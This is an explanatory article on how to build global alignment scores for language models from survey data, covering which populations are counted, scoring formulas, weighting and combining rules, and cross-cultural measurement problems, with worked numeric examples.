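# How to weight populations when scoring an AI system's alignment across the world

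## What a global alignment score is and which choices it contains

A global alignment score is a single number for how closely an AI system, usually a large language model, matches the values or preferences of many populations. A population can be any group that gets its own score, such as a country, a language community or a religious group. Researchers measure the match for each population separately, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and then combine the results. The combined number makes it easy to rank two models, or two versions of the same model.

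Whoever computes a global alignment score has to decide how much a good match with India should count against a poor match with Iceland, because surveys can't settle that question. Often this decision is not stated. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) observes that methods for aligning AI with human values tend to combine the views of many people "often implicitly or indirectly".

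### From survey answers to a score

To compute a global alignment score, researchers usually give a model multiple-choice questions that pollsters have already asked thousands of people, compare the model's answers with the people's answers, and average the result over all the questions.

The practice took its present shape in 2023. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, collected 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared the answers of nine models with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. For each question they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, and set this distribution beside the distribution of the people's answers. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least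 amount of shifting, counted in steps along the answer scale, that turns one distribution into the other. For a question with N ordered answers the largest possible distance is N − 1 steps, so the score is

alignment score = average over questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)].

Suppose a question has four answers running from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of a population choose them, in that order. A model always picks the second answer. To turn the people's distribution into the model's, 50 percent must move one step, 15 percent one step and 5 percent two steps, an average of 0.75 steps. Dividing by three, the largest possible number of steps, gives 0.25, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.75. A model that always picks the last answer scores 0.25. A model scores 1 only if its answers have the same distribution as the people's.

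By this measure, every one of the 60 groups resembled the American public as a whole more closely than any of the nine models did. Those models are long obsolete. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) then applied the method to countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981. Durmus and colleagues tested one model from the AI company Anthropic and found its answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of American and 83 percent of Russian respondents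 chose it. Durmus and colleagues pooled each country's respondents into one distribution and conceded in a footnote that this hides a good deal of disagreement within each country.

More recent work can start from individuals. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, asked each question 20 times and kept each model's most frequent answer. They compared these answers with those of each of 50,116 people, averaged over the questions for each person, and then averaged over people. On the questions that all ten models answered, the scores ran from 0.58 to 0.75. No model can score 1 with a population whose members disagree, because each person is compared with the same single answer. Their formula divides the gap between the model's answer and the person's by the number of answer options,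 while the formula of Santurkar and colleagues divides it by the number of steps from the first option to the last. In the four-answer example, this change raises the score of the model that always picks the second answer from 0.75 to 0.81, so a score is hard to interpret without its formula.

### Matching opinions is only one meaning of alignment

In AI research, "alignment" means more than agreement with a poll. People commonly describe it as getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that this description doesn't specify which values or whose. The description also combines different things. *Justice After Identity* (2026) gives the examples of a system that damages the user's deeper interests by accurately following an instruction, and one that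 reflects majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities.

A system's match with a population also doesn't show whether any particular user finds it aligned with what matters to them. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, treat that as a separate quantity and built a 13-item questionnaire to measure it. They cite a review of 94 papers on value alignment, of which 79 percent neither defined nor described values and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Survey scores have some of the same imprecision. They measure agreement with stated opinions, which is useful to know, but they don't show more than that.

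A close match between a model's answers and a population's is not always desirable. One World Values Survey question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, chose "never justified", as did 91 percent of respondents in New Zealand and 23 percent in Tajikistan. To raise its score for Tajikistan on this question, the model would have to move away from "never". The paper also suggests that models further from Western opinion tend to give more answers that conflict with human rights, but the evidence is thin. The share of such answers ranged only from 11.9 percent for GPT-4 to 15.6 percent for BLOOM, a multilingual model, and those two were among the three models that judged the answers. Llama-3 also had a higher share than Qwen, despite being closer to Western opinion.

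Researchers disagree about whether a higher score is better. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, hypothesise that the ideal model would match the average human opinion. Santurkar and colleagues offered their measure as a way to find failures of representation and warned against optimising it indiscriminately, since a model could raise its score by matching racist views. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, use "alignment" purely descriptively and take no position on whether more of it is better. It is safest to read all of these scores descriptively. A developer who wants to treat a higher score as an improvement needs a separate argument, which will be much easier to make for questions about, say, the importance of leisure than for the question about wife-beating.

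### Four choices between the survey and the global score

How the scores are combined matters because populations disagree, and a model that gives everyone the same answers cannot match all of them. The Wasserstein formula makes this limit exact, since the distance between two populations can never exceed the sum of their distances from the model. So if two populations match each other at 0.6, the model's scores for the two can add up to 1.6 at most. It might reach 0.8 with both, or 1.0 with one and 0.6 with the other. A model that adapts its answers to the user escapes this limit, though Santurkar and colleagues found that prompting their models to answer as members of a group improved the match only modestly. For the model's default answers, a gain for one population will often be a loss for another, and four choices determine how a global score weighs the gain against the loss.

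The first choice is which populations to count. A population without a score has no influence on the result, and in practice those counted tend to be the countries the survey happened to cover.

The next choice is the scale, which covers everything that turns answers into comparable numbers, including the formula and the wording of the prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the average distance between GPT-5.4's plain English answers and those of people in the matching countries was 0.343, where distance runs from 0 to 1. When they asked the model to predict how a person from the country would answer, the distance fell to 0.270. The scale can also change which country ranks first. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with 20 countries and found that India was the best match by raw distance. They attributed this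 to luck, because the models' answers tend towards a global middle ground and India happens to lie near it. Once they corrected for each country's distance from the world average, the United States came first by a wide margin. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) shows that a different method of reading off a model's answers changed the order of 66 countries, though it moved the scores of English-speaking ones by at most 0.012.

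The third choice is the weights, which set how much each population's score influences the total. Liu and colleagues report an overall score of 0.862 for GPT-5, a plain average over 66 countries and regions, so Mongolia counts as much as China. Wightman and colleagues deliberately left out the survey's population weights to stop large countries from driving the results. But their overall score is an average over respondents, so each country counts roughly in proportion to the number of people interviewed there. That weighting is hard to defend as a principle, and they don't try to, since they were interested in differences between groups. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, measures something else but states the weights openly. The study asked three models about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, mapped the answers to 197 countries and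 territories by official language, and published a world average with a note that it is unweighted. Readers can tell from the note that neither the number of inhabitants nor the number of AI users affects the average.

The last choice is the combining rule, the formula that turns scores and weights into one number. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. In a mean, the higher score offsets the lower one. Maximin prevents this by ranking systems only by the score of their worst-served population. Other rules allow partial offsetting.

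These four choices refine an older division of the problem. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) discusses AI systems that would act on the combined ethical views of society. It divides their design into standing (whose views are included), measurement (how designers find out what those views are) and aggregation (how they combine them). Standing corresponds to the first choice above and measurement to the second. Aggregation covers both the weights and the combining rule, which are worth separating because a mean depends on the weights but a minimum does not.

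Baum also argued that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI or to the public. Any procedure for deciding who counts has to start with a group that already counts, just as women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. The same problem applies to a score, because someone would have to decide how to weight the responses to a global poll on weighting populations. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that people could manipulate society's combined values to bias the systems that follow them, which is one more reason to settle the choices before seeing the results.

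### One set of scores, three winners

An invented example shows how much the last two choices affect the result. Five populations, A to E, have a billion members in total, and three models have the following alignment scores.

| Population | People (millions) | Share of total | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 300 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
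| C | 80 | 8% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D | 18 | 1.8% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| E | 2 | 0.2% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Population weighting multiplies each population's score by its share of the total and adds the products. For model X this gives 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.018 × 0.50 + 0.002 × 0.30, or 0.838. Equal group weighting gives each population a weight of one fifth, whatever its size. The minimum uses only the lowest score in each column.

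| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with population weighting | 0.838 | 0.709 | 0.600 | X |
| Mean with equal group weighting | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.600 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.600 | Z |

Each rule ranks a different model first on the same data, and the minimum reverses the order that population weighting produces. Model X comes first under population weighting because of population A, which contributes 0.54 of X's 0.838. Equal weighting reduces A's weight from 60 percent to 20, and Y passes X because it scores better in C, D and E. Under the minimum, the 2 million members of E determine the ranking, because X and Y both score lowest in E, while Z scores no lower there than in any other population.

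All three results are correct. Population weighting gives the expected score when one of the billion people is picked at random and assigned their population's score. Equal group weighting gives the expected score when one of the five populations is picked at random, and the minimum is the score of the population that fares worst. Someone who reports "the global alignment" of model X without naming the rule could truthfully report 0.84, 0.62 or 0.30.

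The earlier choices can also change the winner. Suppose no survey has ever reached population E, which contains one person in five hundred, so E drops out of the table. With population weighting, X still wins, and its score rises from 0.838 to 0.839. But if each system is scored by its minimum across populations, the scores become 0.50 for X, 0.70 for Y and 0.60 for Z, and first place moves from Z to Y.

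## Deciding which populations are counted

Dropping population E from the example changed the top model under the minimum from Z to Y, although E held only one person in five hundred. Real surveys leave out much larger populations. Someone must also decide how to divide the people a survey does reach into populations. Deciding whom to leave out and how to group the rest assigns weight to populations before anyone has discussed a weighting.

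### Populations that the surveys miss

Alignment researchers rely on the World Values Survey more than on any other source. The widest recent version of its data is the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which GESIS, a German social science archive, helped create by merging the survey with the European Values Study. It has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. Only eight of these are African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. The dataset omits the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Afghanistan and Nepal, which together have more than 300 million people. Equal group weighting therefore gives no weight to these six countries and 1/92 of the total to Andorra, which has fewer than 100,000 inhabitants.

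The World Values Survey reports covering nearly 95 percent of the world's population, but that figure counts every society it has reached since 1981, and a score usually draws on a single round. Even with 95 percent coverage, averaging over only the people reached amounts to assuming that everyone else scores exactly their average. If the 95 percent average 0.80 and the remaining 5 percent could score anything from 0 to 1, the true population-weighted score lies between 0.76 and 0.81. That range is tolerable for a mean, but missing populations are a much bigger problem when the score is the minimum across populations, because the data cannot rule out that a missing population scores lowest of all.

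The World Values Survey misses some people even in the countries it covers. It samples adults in private households, which excludes people in prisons, care homes and camps. It requires translations of the questionnaire only for languages that at least 15 percent of the population speak. GESIS lists Hindi as the only interview language for India's 2023 fieldwork. The World Values Survey's *Study Description* reports that interviewers there used ten languages in the 2006–07 round, including Assamese and Telugu. The lists show only Turkish for Turkey and only Arabic for Iraq, so Kurdish speakers could take part only if they also spoke the majority language. *A New Way to Look at the Data* adds that respondents to such surveys are mostly literate and willing to fill in a questionnaire.

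A language group missing from a country's sample is harder to spot than a missing country. Weighting India's score by its population applies the answers of people who could be interviewed in Hindi to all 1.4 billion Indians. Tamil speakers are therefore counted, but with a score based on other people's answers.

New data may close some of the gaps. The eighth round of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan, and the European Values Study started new fieldwork in December 2025. Until the country lists are published, a global score should come with a list of the populations it omits.

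### How splitting a population changes the winner

Now suppose that everyone in the example has been surveyed. Under equal group weighting, model Y beats model X by 0.68 to 0.62. Someone then divides population A into provinces that each have exactly A's scores, while people's opinions and the models stay the same.

| Populations | Total weight of A | Model X | Model Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
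| A, B, C, D, E | 20% | 0.620 | 0.680 | Y |
| A split into two provinces, plus B to E | 33% | 0.667 | 0.683 | Y |
| A split into three provinces, plus B to E | 43% | 0.700 | 0.686 | X |

Splitting A into three provinces makes seven populations, so under equal weighting X scores (3 × 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.30) / 7, or 0.70. The split more than doubles A's weight. Under population weighting, X stays at 0.838 and Y at 0.709 because the provinces' weights still add up to A's 60 percent.

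Existing datasets contain splits like this. GESIS lists Northern Ireland separately from Great Britain, Puerto Rico separately from the United States, and Hong Kong and Macau separately from China. There are reasons for each entry, but nobody chose them with a global alignment score in mind, and a plain average over the list gives the United Kingdom twice the weight of France.

Merging populations causes the opposite problem. If D and E become one population, with scores averaged over their 20 million members, model Y scores 0.76 there, which hides its 0.40 in E. Y then beats Z under the minimum, 0.70 to 0.60, as it did when nobody had surveyed E, even though all of E's members are now in the data.

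When populations are weighted by size, merging or splitting them doesn't change the overall score if each population's score is the average of its members' scores, as in the method of Wightman and colleagues. But if researchers first pool the members' answers into one distribution, as Santurkar and colleagues did, drawing larger populations can raise the score without any improvement in the model. Suppose the north of a country unanimously answers yes to a yes-or-no question and the equally large south unanimously answers no. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 matches the pooled country perfectly and scores 1. If north and south are scored separately, each gets 0.5, so their weighted mean is also 0.5.

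### Countries, languages, religions, classes or individuals

One way to justify a partition is that the people in each population resemble one another and differ from outsiders, so a single score describes them reasonably well. None of the usual units meets this test very well.

Countries are practical units because governments, school systems and much of the media stop at the border, and nearly all the survey data are sorted by country. But Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) point out in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* that colonial powers drew many borders with little regard for the people living there. The British created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies of work-related values, such as how readily people accept unequal power, and found that only 16 to 21 percent of the variance lay between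 countries. Even that range is probably too high, because each data point was a sample's average and not one person's answer. They also cite a reanalysis of individual answers in which country explained 1 to 7 percent of the variance.

Social class did better on some values. Occupation, sorted into only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variance in the acceptance of unequal power. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may be closer in work values to a lawyer in Shanghai than to a construction worker a few blocks away. But for the preference for competition over care, country explained 18.5 percent of the variance and occupation 12.8 percent. Taras and colleagues also measured only four values, all from a framework built for the workplace, where one would expect occupation to matter.

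Populations can also be divided by religion, across national borders. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) compared religious groups using World Values Survey data, which covered 243,118 people in 88 countries according to the London School of Economics summary *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*. People who shared a religion were more alike than people who did not, both within a country and across countries. Christians, Jews and Buddhists differed little from non-religious people on many dimensions, while Hindus and Druze differed a lot. Dividing populations by religion would therefore separate some groups that differ a good deal and others that hardly differ.

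The case for counting populations by language is that people use a model in a language, and a developer can often improve one language at a time. But language is an uneven proxy for values. Interviewers used only Spanish in 13 of the 92 countries and territories in the joint dataset, from Argentina to Spain, so dividing by language would merge all 13 into one population. In Africa, it would instead split single countries into many populations. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) notes that the survey's ethnic categories put 99.47 percent of Zambians into one group, "Black", while the same respondents speak 18 languages, the largest of which accounts for 36.6 percent. In Venezuela, every respondent speaks Spanish, but the racial categories divide the sample. Desmet and colleagues had to choose country by country which question to treat as ethnicity,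 and anyone who scores ethnic groups has to do the same.

In one study, ethnic groups accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the variance in values within a country. Grouping people by country instead gave a share about five times larger. The remaining variance was among people in the same group.

That favours the last candidate, the individual. Scoring each person separately avoids having to divide people into groups, and a mean over a representative sample gives everyone the same weight. But individual scores make it hard to tell who is badly served. The lowest of fifty thousand scores probably belongs to someone with very unusual opinions or someone who ticked boxes at random, and a developer can't do much with it. To learn from the low scores, the developer has to look for what those people have in common, which means grouping them again.

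### What country and class explain in Europe

All these studies compare people's values with each other. An alignment score compares people's values with a model's answers, and two groups with different values can be equally far from a model. For choosing units, it is more useful to know which groupings separate well served people from badly served ones. Wightman and colleagues could test this directly because they had scored their ten models against each of the 50,116 respondents, who live in 29 European countries and Israel. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers also knew each respondent's country and 15 socio-demographic variables, including education, income, occupation and religion.

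The largest gap was between countries. Averaged over the ten models, people in Sweden scored 0.0896 higher than people in Bulgaria. Scores were generally high in Scandinavian and central European countries and low in some Balkan and Baltic ones. Among the 15 variables, religious denomination produced the widest gap, 0.051, with Protestants at the top and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians at the bottom. A single category for Christians would have merged groups from opposite ends of that range. Muslims had the lowest scores of any socio-demographic group, 0.035 below the average.

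Scores rose steadily with income and with education, where they jumped noticeably between master's degrees and doctorates. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Women scored higher than men, but by less than 0.01. Wightman and colleagues suspect that part of the pattern comes from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which the models either refused to answer or favoured equal rights. If so, the low scores of religious respondents reflect disagreement on specific topics more than a general distance between their values and the models' answers.

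The gap between the top and bottom group is a crude measure, because thirty countries are more likely to include an extreme score than a handful of denominations. So the researchers also measured how much of the variation in individual scores they could predict. Country alone explained 7.3 percent for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 percent for the other eight models. For every model, country explained at least about as much as all 15 socio-demographic variables together. Country and those variables combined explained the most, up to 42.8 percent.

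To test whether Sweden scores higher only because more Swedes are educated and well off, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and the other variables. The spread between countries barely shrank. For the model with the largest change, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0168 to 0.0143. The reweighting did not fully even out religion, which could still explain a small part of the remaining differences.

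The result changed when Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions on basic values. Each of these describes a person, for instance someone who finds it important to be rich, and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less than before, both in absolute terms and compared with the socio-demographic variables. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, country still explained considerably more than those variables. Wightman and colleagues think the broader set of questions, which also covers trust in institutions, climate change and European unification, may partly reflect a country's political climate and media. The best unit therefore depends on what the score is meant to measure. There is good reason to keep countries when scoring political opinions, but they are a weaker choice for basic values.

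Their method also shows how dividing a population into groups can affect the weight each group gets. Within each country, they used post-stratification, which reweights a sample so that its groups have the same shares as in the real population. They did not scale countries by population, because they wanted to keep large countries from dominating the results. As a result, Greece, with 2,757 respondents, counts about 1.6 times as much in their overall average as the United Kingdom, with 1,684. This does little harm to their comparisons between groups, but it makes the overall average unsuitable as a score for Europe.

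### Whether a country has one culture to match

Scoring a model against a country assumes that the country's people share answers the model can match. If they are divided into camps, their average answer may be one that few of them would give. Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory to check whether a group shares answers, and *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied it to language models.

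The method starts by correlating every respondent's answers with every other respondent's. If a group shares one culture, a single pattern explains much of the agreement among its members, and the share of variance it explains measures the strength of the consensus. Each person then gets a "competence" score for how closely they follow the pattern. An average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence, gives the group's consensus answer to each question. When no single pattern stands out, the group has no consensus for an AI system to match.

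Pothugunta and Lalor used World Values Survey data from ten countries, covering 12 subject areas. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, to answer as someone from each country would, using six different prompts. They treated the resulting 60 sets of answers per country as an artificial population and compared its consensus with the human one. For religious values and corruption, the two matched on at least 80 percent of questions on each subject, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. On science and technology, the models also agreed with each other more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on only 36 to 48 percent of questions. A score based on average answers would rate the models highly on corruption and religion without showing that they portray these countries as more united than they are.

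The study leaves mostly open whether a given country has one culture. Pothugunta and Lalor sorted the countries beforehand into five "single-culture" ones (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five "multi-culture" ones (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They based this on ethnic fractionalisation, the chance that two random inhabitants belong to different ethnic groups, rather than on a test for consensus. Ethnic fractionalisation is a poor guide to cultural diversity, since Desmet and colleagues found no correlation across countries between ethnic diversity and diversity of values. In its summary of their work, the American Economic Association uses Germany, one of the five "single-culture" countries, as its example of a country with little ethnic diversity and a variety of cultures.

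Perhaps unsurprisingly, then, the two groups of countries hardly differed. After correction for multiple comparisons, the match between model and human consensus did not differ significantly between them in any of the 12 areas. Pothugunta and Lalor also compared the gap in strength between the models' consensus and the people's. This gap differed significantly between the two groups only in "happiness and well-being", where the sample questions ask how often a family went without food, medicine or shelter in the past year. Those questions are about living conditions, so agreement on them is weak evidence of a shared culture.

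The method seems more useful than this first application. Someone building a score could run the consensus test on the human answers from each candidate population before evaluating any model. A population that fails could be split, or at least given a warning next to its score.

### The reply that some groups are real

There is a good case that splitting A into three provinces is worse than counting countries, even though the evidence so far might suggest that every partition is arbitrary. Kurds, Catholics and Nigerians recognise themselves as groups and often face the same laws or the same discrimination, whereas someone drew the provinces of A only to make model X win.

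Survey evidence supports the reply. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, asked 5,629 adults in 13 countries to pick the three identities, out of 19, that matter most to their culture. Religion or tradition came first with 48 percent, ahead of family (39), nationality (36) and ethnicity or tribe (34). Answers varied a lot by country, with 70 percent of Nigerians but only 12 percent of Italians choosing ethnicity or tribe. Groups can also matter far more than their share of the variance suggests. Desmet and colleagues found that civil war is more likely where ethnic and cultural divisions coincide, even though ethnic groups differ little on average.

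However, the reply does not single out one way of dividing people into groups. In van Liemt and colleagues' survey, only 12 percent of people chose socioeconomic status and 11 percent chose occupation, but in the European data, how well people are served clearly differs by class and education. The groups that people identify with are therefore not the same as the groups that a model serves unequally. Everyone also belongs to several real groups at once. A Hausa-speaking Muslim nurse in Nigeria could be counted by country, language, religion or occupation, and would get a different score and a different weight each time.

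More importantly, the reply supports giving a real group its own score, but not giving it the same weight as every other group. Catalans are as real a group as Spaniards, but that doesn't mean Spain should gain weight when somebody starts scoring Catalonia separately.

Whoever splits a population can make the parts share the weight of the whole. In the example, A's three provinces would then get one fifteenth each instead of one seventh, X would stay at 0.62 and Y at 0.68, and a badly served province would still show up in the list of scores. This stops anyone from gaining weight by subdividing, as long as the top level of the list is fixed before the scores are known. Someone still has to judge what belongs on the top level, for instance whether Puerto Rico shares the weight of the United States or has its own.

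## Putting every population's score on a common scale

A score of 0.7 in Japan may not mean the same thing as a score of 0.7 in Kenya. The score depends on people's values, but also on how much they disagree, how readily they tick "strongly agree" and how researchers obtained the model's answers. A global score adds or compares these numbers, so differences that have nothing to do with values can determine which model ranks first.

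### Three measures applied to one question

In the earlier example, 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of a population chose the first, second, third and fourth of four ordered answers. A model that always picks the second answer has a Wasserstein score of 0.75, and so does a model that always picks the first. Both are an average of 0.75 steps away from people's answers, out of a possible three. For the model that picks the first answer, 30 percent of people are one step away, 15 percent are two steps away and 5 percent are three.

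Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the answers. It compares the people's distribution P and the model's distribution Q with their average M:

divergence = ½ × sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common, so 1 minus the divergence can serve as an alignment score. For the model that always picks the second answer, M is 25, 65, 7.5 and 2.5 percent. The two sums are 0.365 and 0.621, which gives a divergence of 0.49 and a score of 0.51. The model that always picks the first answer scores 0.69. The two models tie on Wasserstein distance, but the one that gives the most popular answer has a clearly lower Jensen-Shannon divergence.

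The better measure depends on the question. If the answers run from "a great deal" to "not at all", a near miss should score better than a distant one, but Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the answers. That doesn't matter when the answers are unordered, such as political parties. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore use Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, for unordered ones.

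A third measure is the mean user rating. Suppose 40 percent of a population's users give a model five stars, 30 percent four, 20 percent three and 10 percent two. The mean is 4.0, or 0.75 when rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. This is the same number as the Wasserstein score above, but it measures satisfaction, which also depends on things like speed and fluency. The rating also depends on how generous the users are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out, combining grades makes sense only if they mean the same to everyone, and some people grade more harshly than others. A population that is just as satisfied but always gives one star less would score 0.50.

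### How scores change when values don't

The next table uses Wasserstein scores for a question with five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Model's answer | Everyone agrees | 60% agree, 40% disagree | 60% strongly agree, 40% strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "agree" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Always "neither" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly over all five | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

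The model that always agrees loses 0.20 when the population is divided, even though it still sides with the majority. It loses another 0.25 when people choose the extreme answers. These people may feel more strongly, or they may hold the same opinions as the people in the middle column and say "strongly" more often. In the second case, the 0.25 comes from a habit of using the answer scale in a certain way regardless of the question, which survey researchers call a response style.

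Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a study of 45 countries which had found that people's reported experience of love rises with a country's development and then declines. After they corrected for people's tendency to choose the ends of the scale, the standardised coefficient for this curve shrank from −0.29 to −0.14, and they could no longer rule out a coefficient of zero. There is no agreed best correction, so they recommend trying several. People can also tend to agree with whatever a question states. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* notes that this raises the averages of positively worded questions. An AI system with the same tendency would match such a population more closely without sharing its values.

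The model that always answers "neither" has a different advantage. Its Wasserstein score can't fall below 0.50 in any population, because no answer is more than two of the scale's four steps from the midpoint. A developer who ranks models by their lowest score would reward this evasiveness. Under Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same model would score 0 wherever nobody chooses "neither".

### Mongolia's high score and how researchers obtain the answers

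The problem in the bottom row of the table has occurred in practice. *Speak vs. Know* asked models what percentage of people would choose each answer, without naming a country. Mongolia was the second-best match among 66 countries and regions for OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model trained on virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, and so were the model's. The paper also reports scores for a baseline that spreads its answers evenly on every question and so contains no information about anyone.

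| | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's stated percentages | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| Evenly spread answers | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |
| Difference | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The model's raw score for Mongolia is about as good as its score for the United States and far better than its score for Myanmar. But its improvement over a baseline of evenly spread answers is almost as small for Mongolia as for Myanmar.

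Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer as its next word, which are usually concentrated on one or two options. When three models had to predict a particular group's opinion, the answer with the highest next-word probability differed from the answer with the highest stated percentage on 37 percent of questions. The stated percentages earned higher alignment scores, averaging 0.843 to 0.875 per model against 0.765 to 0.804 for the probabilities, but they often favoured an answer that the model would not give.

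*Speak vs. Know* therefore combines the two in a weighted mixture, fitted to mostly keep the answer the model would give while staying close to the stated percentages. Replacing the stated percentages with this mixture moved Mongolia down by an average of 11.3 places across six models and the Netherlands up by 15.2. For Llama-3.1-70B, Mongolia fell from 15th to 39th. The overall order changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. The United States stayed in the top three for every model, and Myanmar, Egypt, Libya and Iraq stayed near the bottom. Scores in the middle of the list are so close together that Mongolia's average fall of 11 places came from a drop of only 0.034. Exact ranks are therefore not very useful to report, but the finding that a country is among the worst served seems fairly robust to the choice between the stated percentages and the mixture.

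It is less clear that the mixture gives the right ranking. In 10 of 12 comparisons, its scores tracked the models' knowledge of everyday life in each country better than the stated percentages did. But the comparisons covered only 11 countries, and a model's knowledge of customs, such as what people eat at weddings, doesn't show that its answers reflect those people's values.

Prompt wording adds further noise. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten value questions to 12 models while varying the wording and the random seed. In 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question, this noise was larger than the spread between models. They summed the two sources of noise, which gives an upper bound, and most of their models were small. But switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone also tended to push models in the same direction, towards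 secular and self-expressive values, and averaging over more questions won't remove this shift. On a map that places countries by their values, tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries, and Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

Refusals cause another mismatch, because researchers can score a model only on the questions it answers. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked models to predict how people in a given country would answer, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer 96.7 percent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 79.0 percent of the time. A fair comparison would use only the questions that both models answered.

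### Whether a question means the same everywhere

Even a perfect reading of the model's answers leaves open whether people in different countries understood the question in the same way. Survey researchers study this under the name of measurement invariance, usually by taking several questions meant to capture one value and checking how the answers hang together in each country. They distinguish three levels:

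- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country.
- Metric invariance also requires that a given increase in the underlying value moves the answers by the same amount everywhere.
- Scalar invariance requires, in addition, that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

Comparing the average answers of two countries normally requires scalar invariance, which surveys often fail to reach. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes tests in which the 21 value questions in the European Social Survey reached metric but not scalar invariance, so comparing country averages on them may not be meaningful. However, a later review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, considers comparisons on these questions valid for three of four broad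 groups of values. It advises against comparing averages on the main questionnaire for moral values.

The World Values Survey seems to do worse. Wightman and colleagues cite research by Alemán and Woods, which found that its value scales lack even metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This is a problem for global scores because the survey with the widest coverage also has the answers that are hardest to compare. Even within Europe, questions about family and gender roles differ in meaning from place to place, according to *Clusters of cultures*. These are among the topics on which models and religious respondents seem to disagree most.

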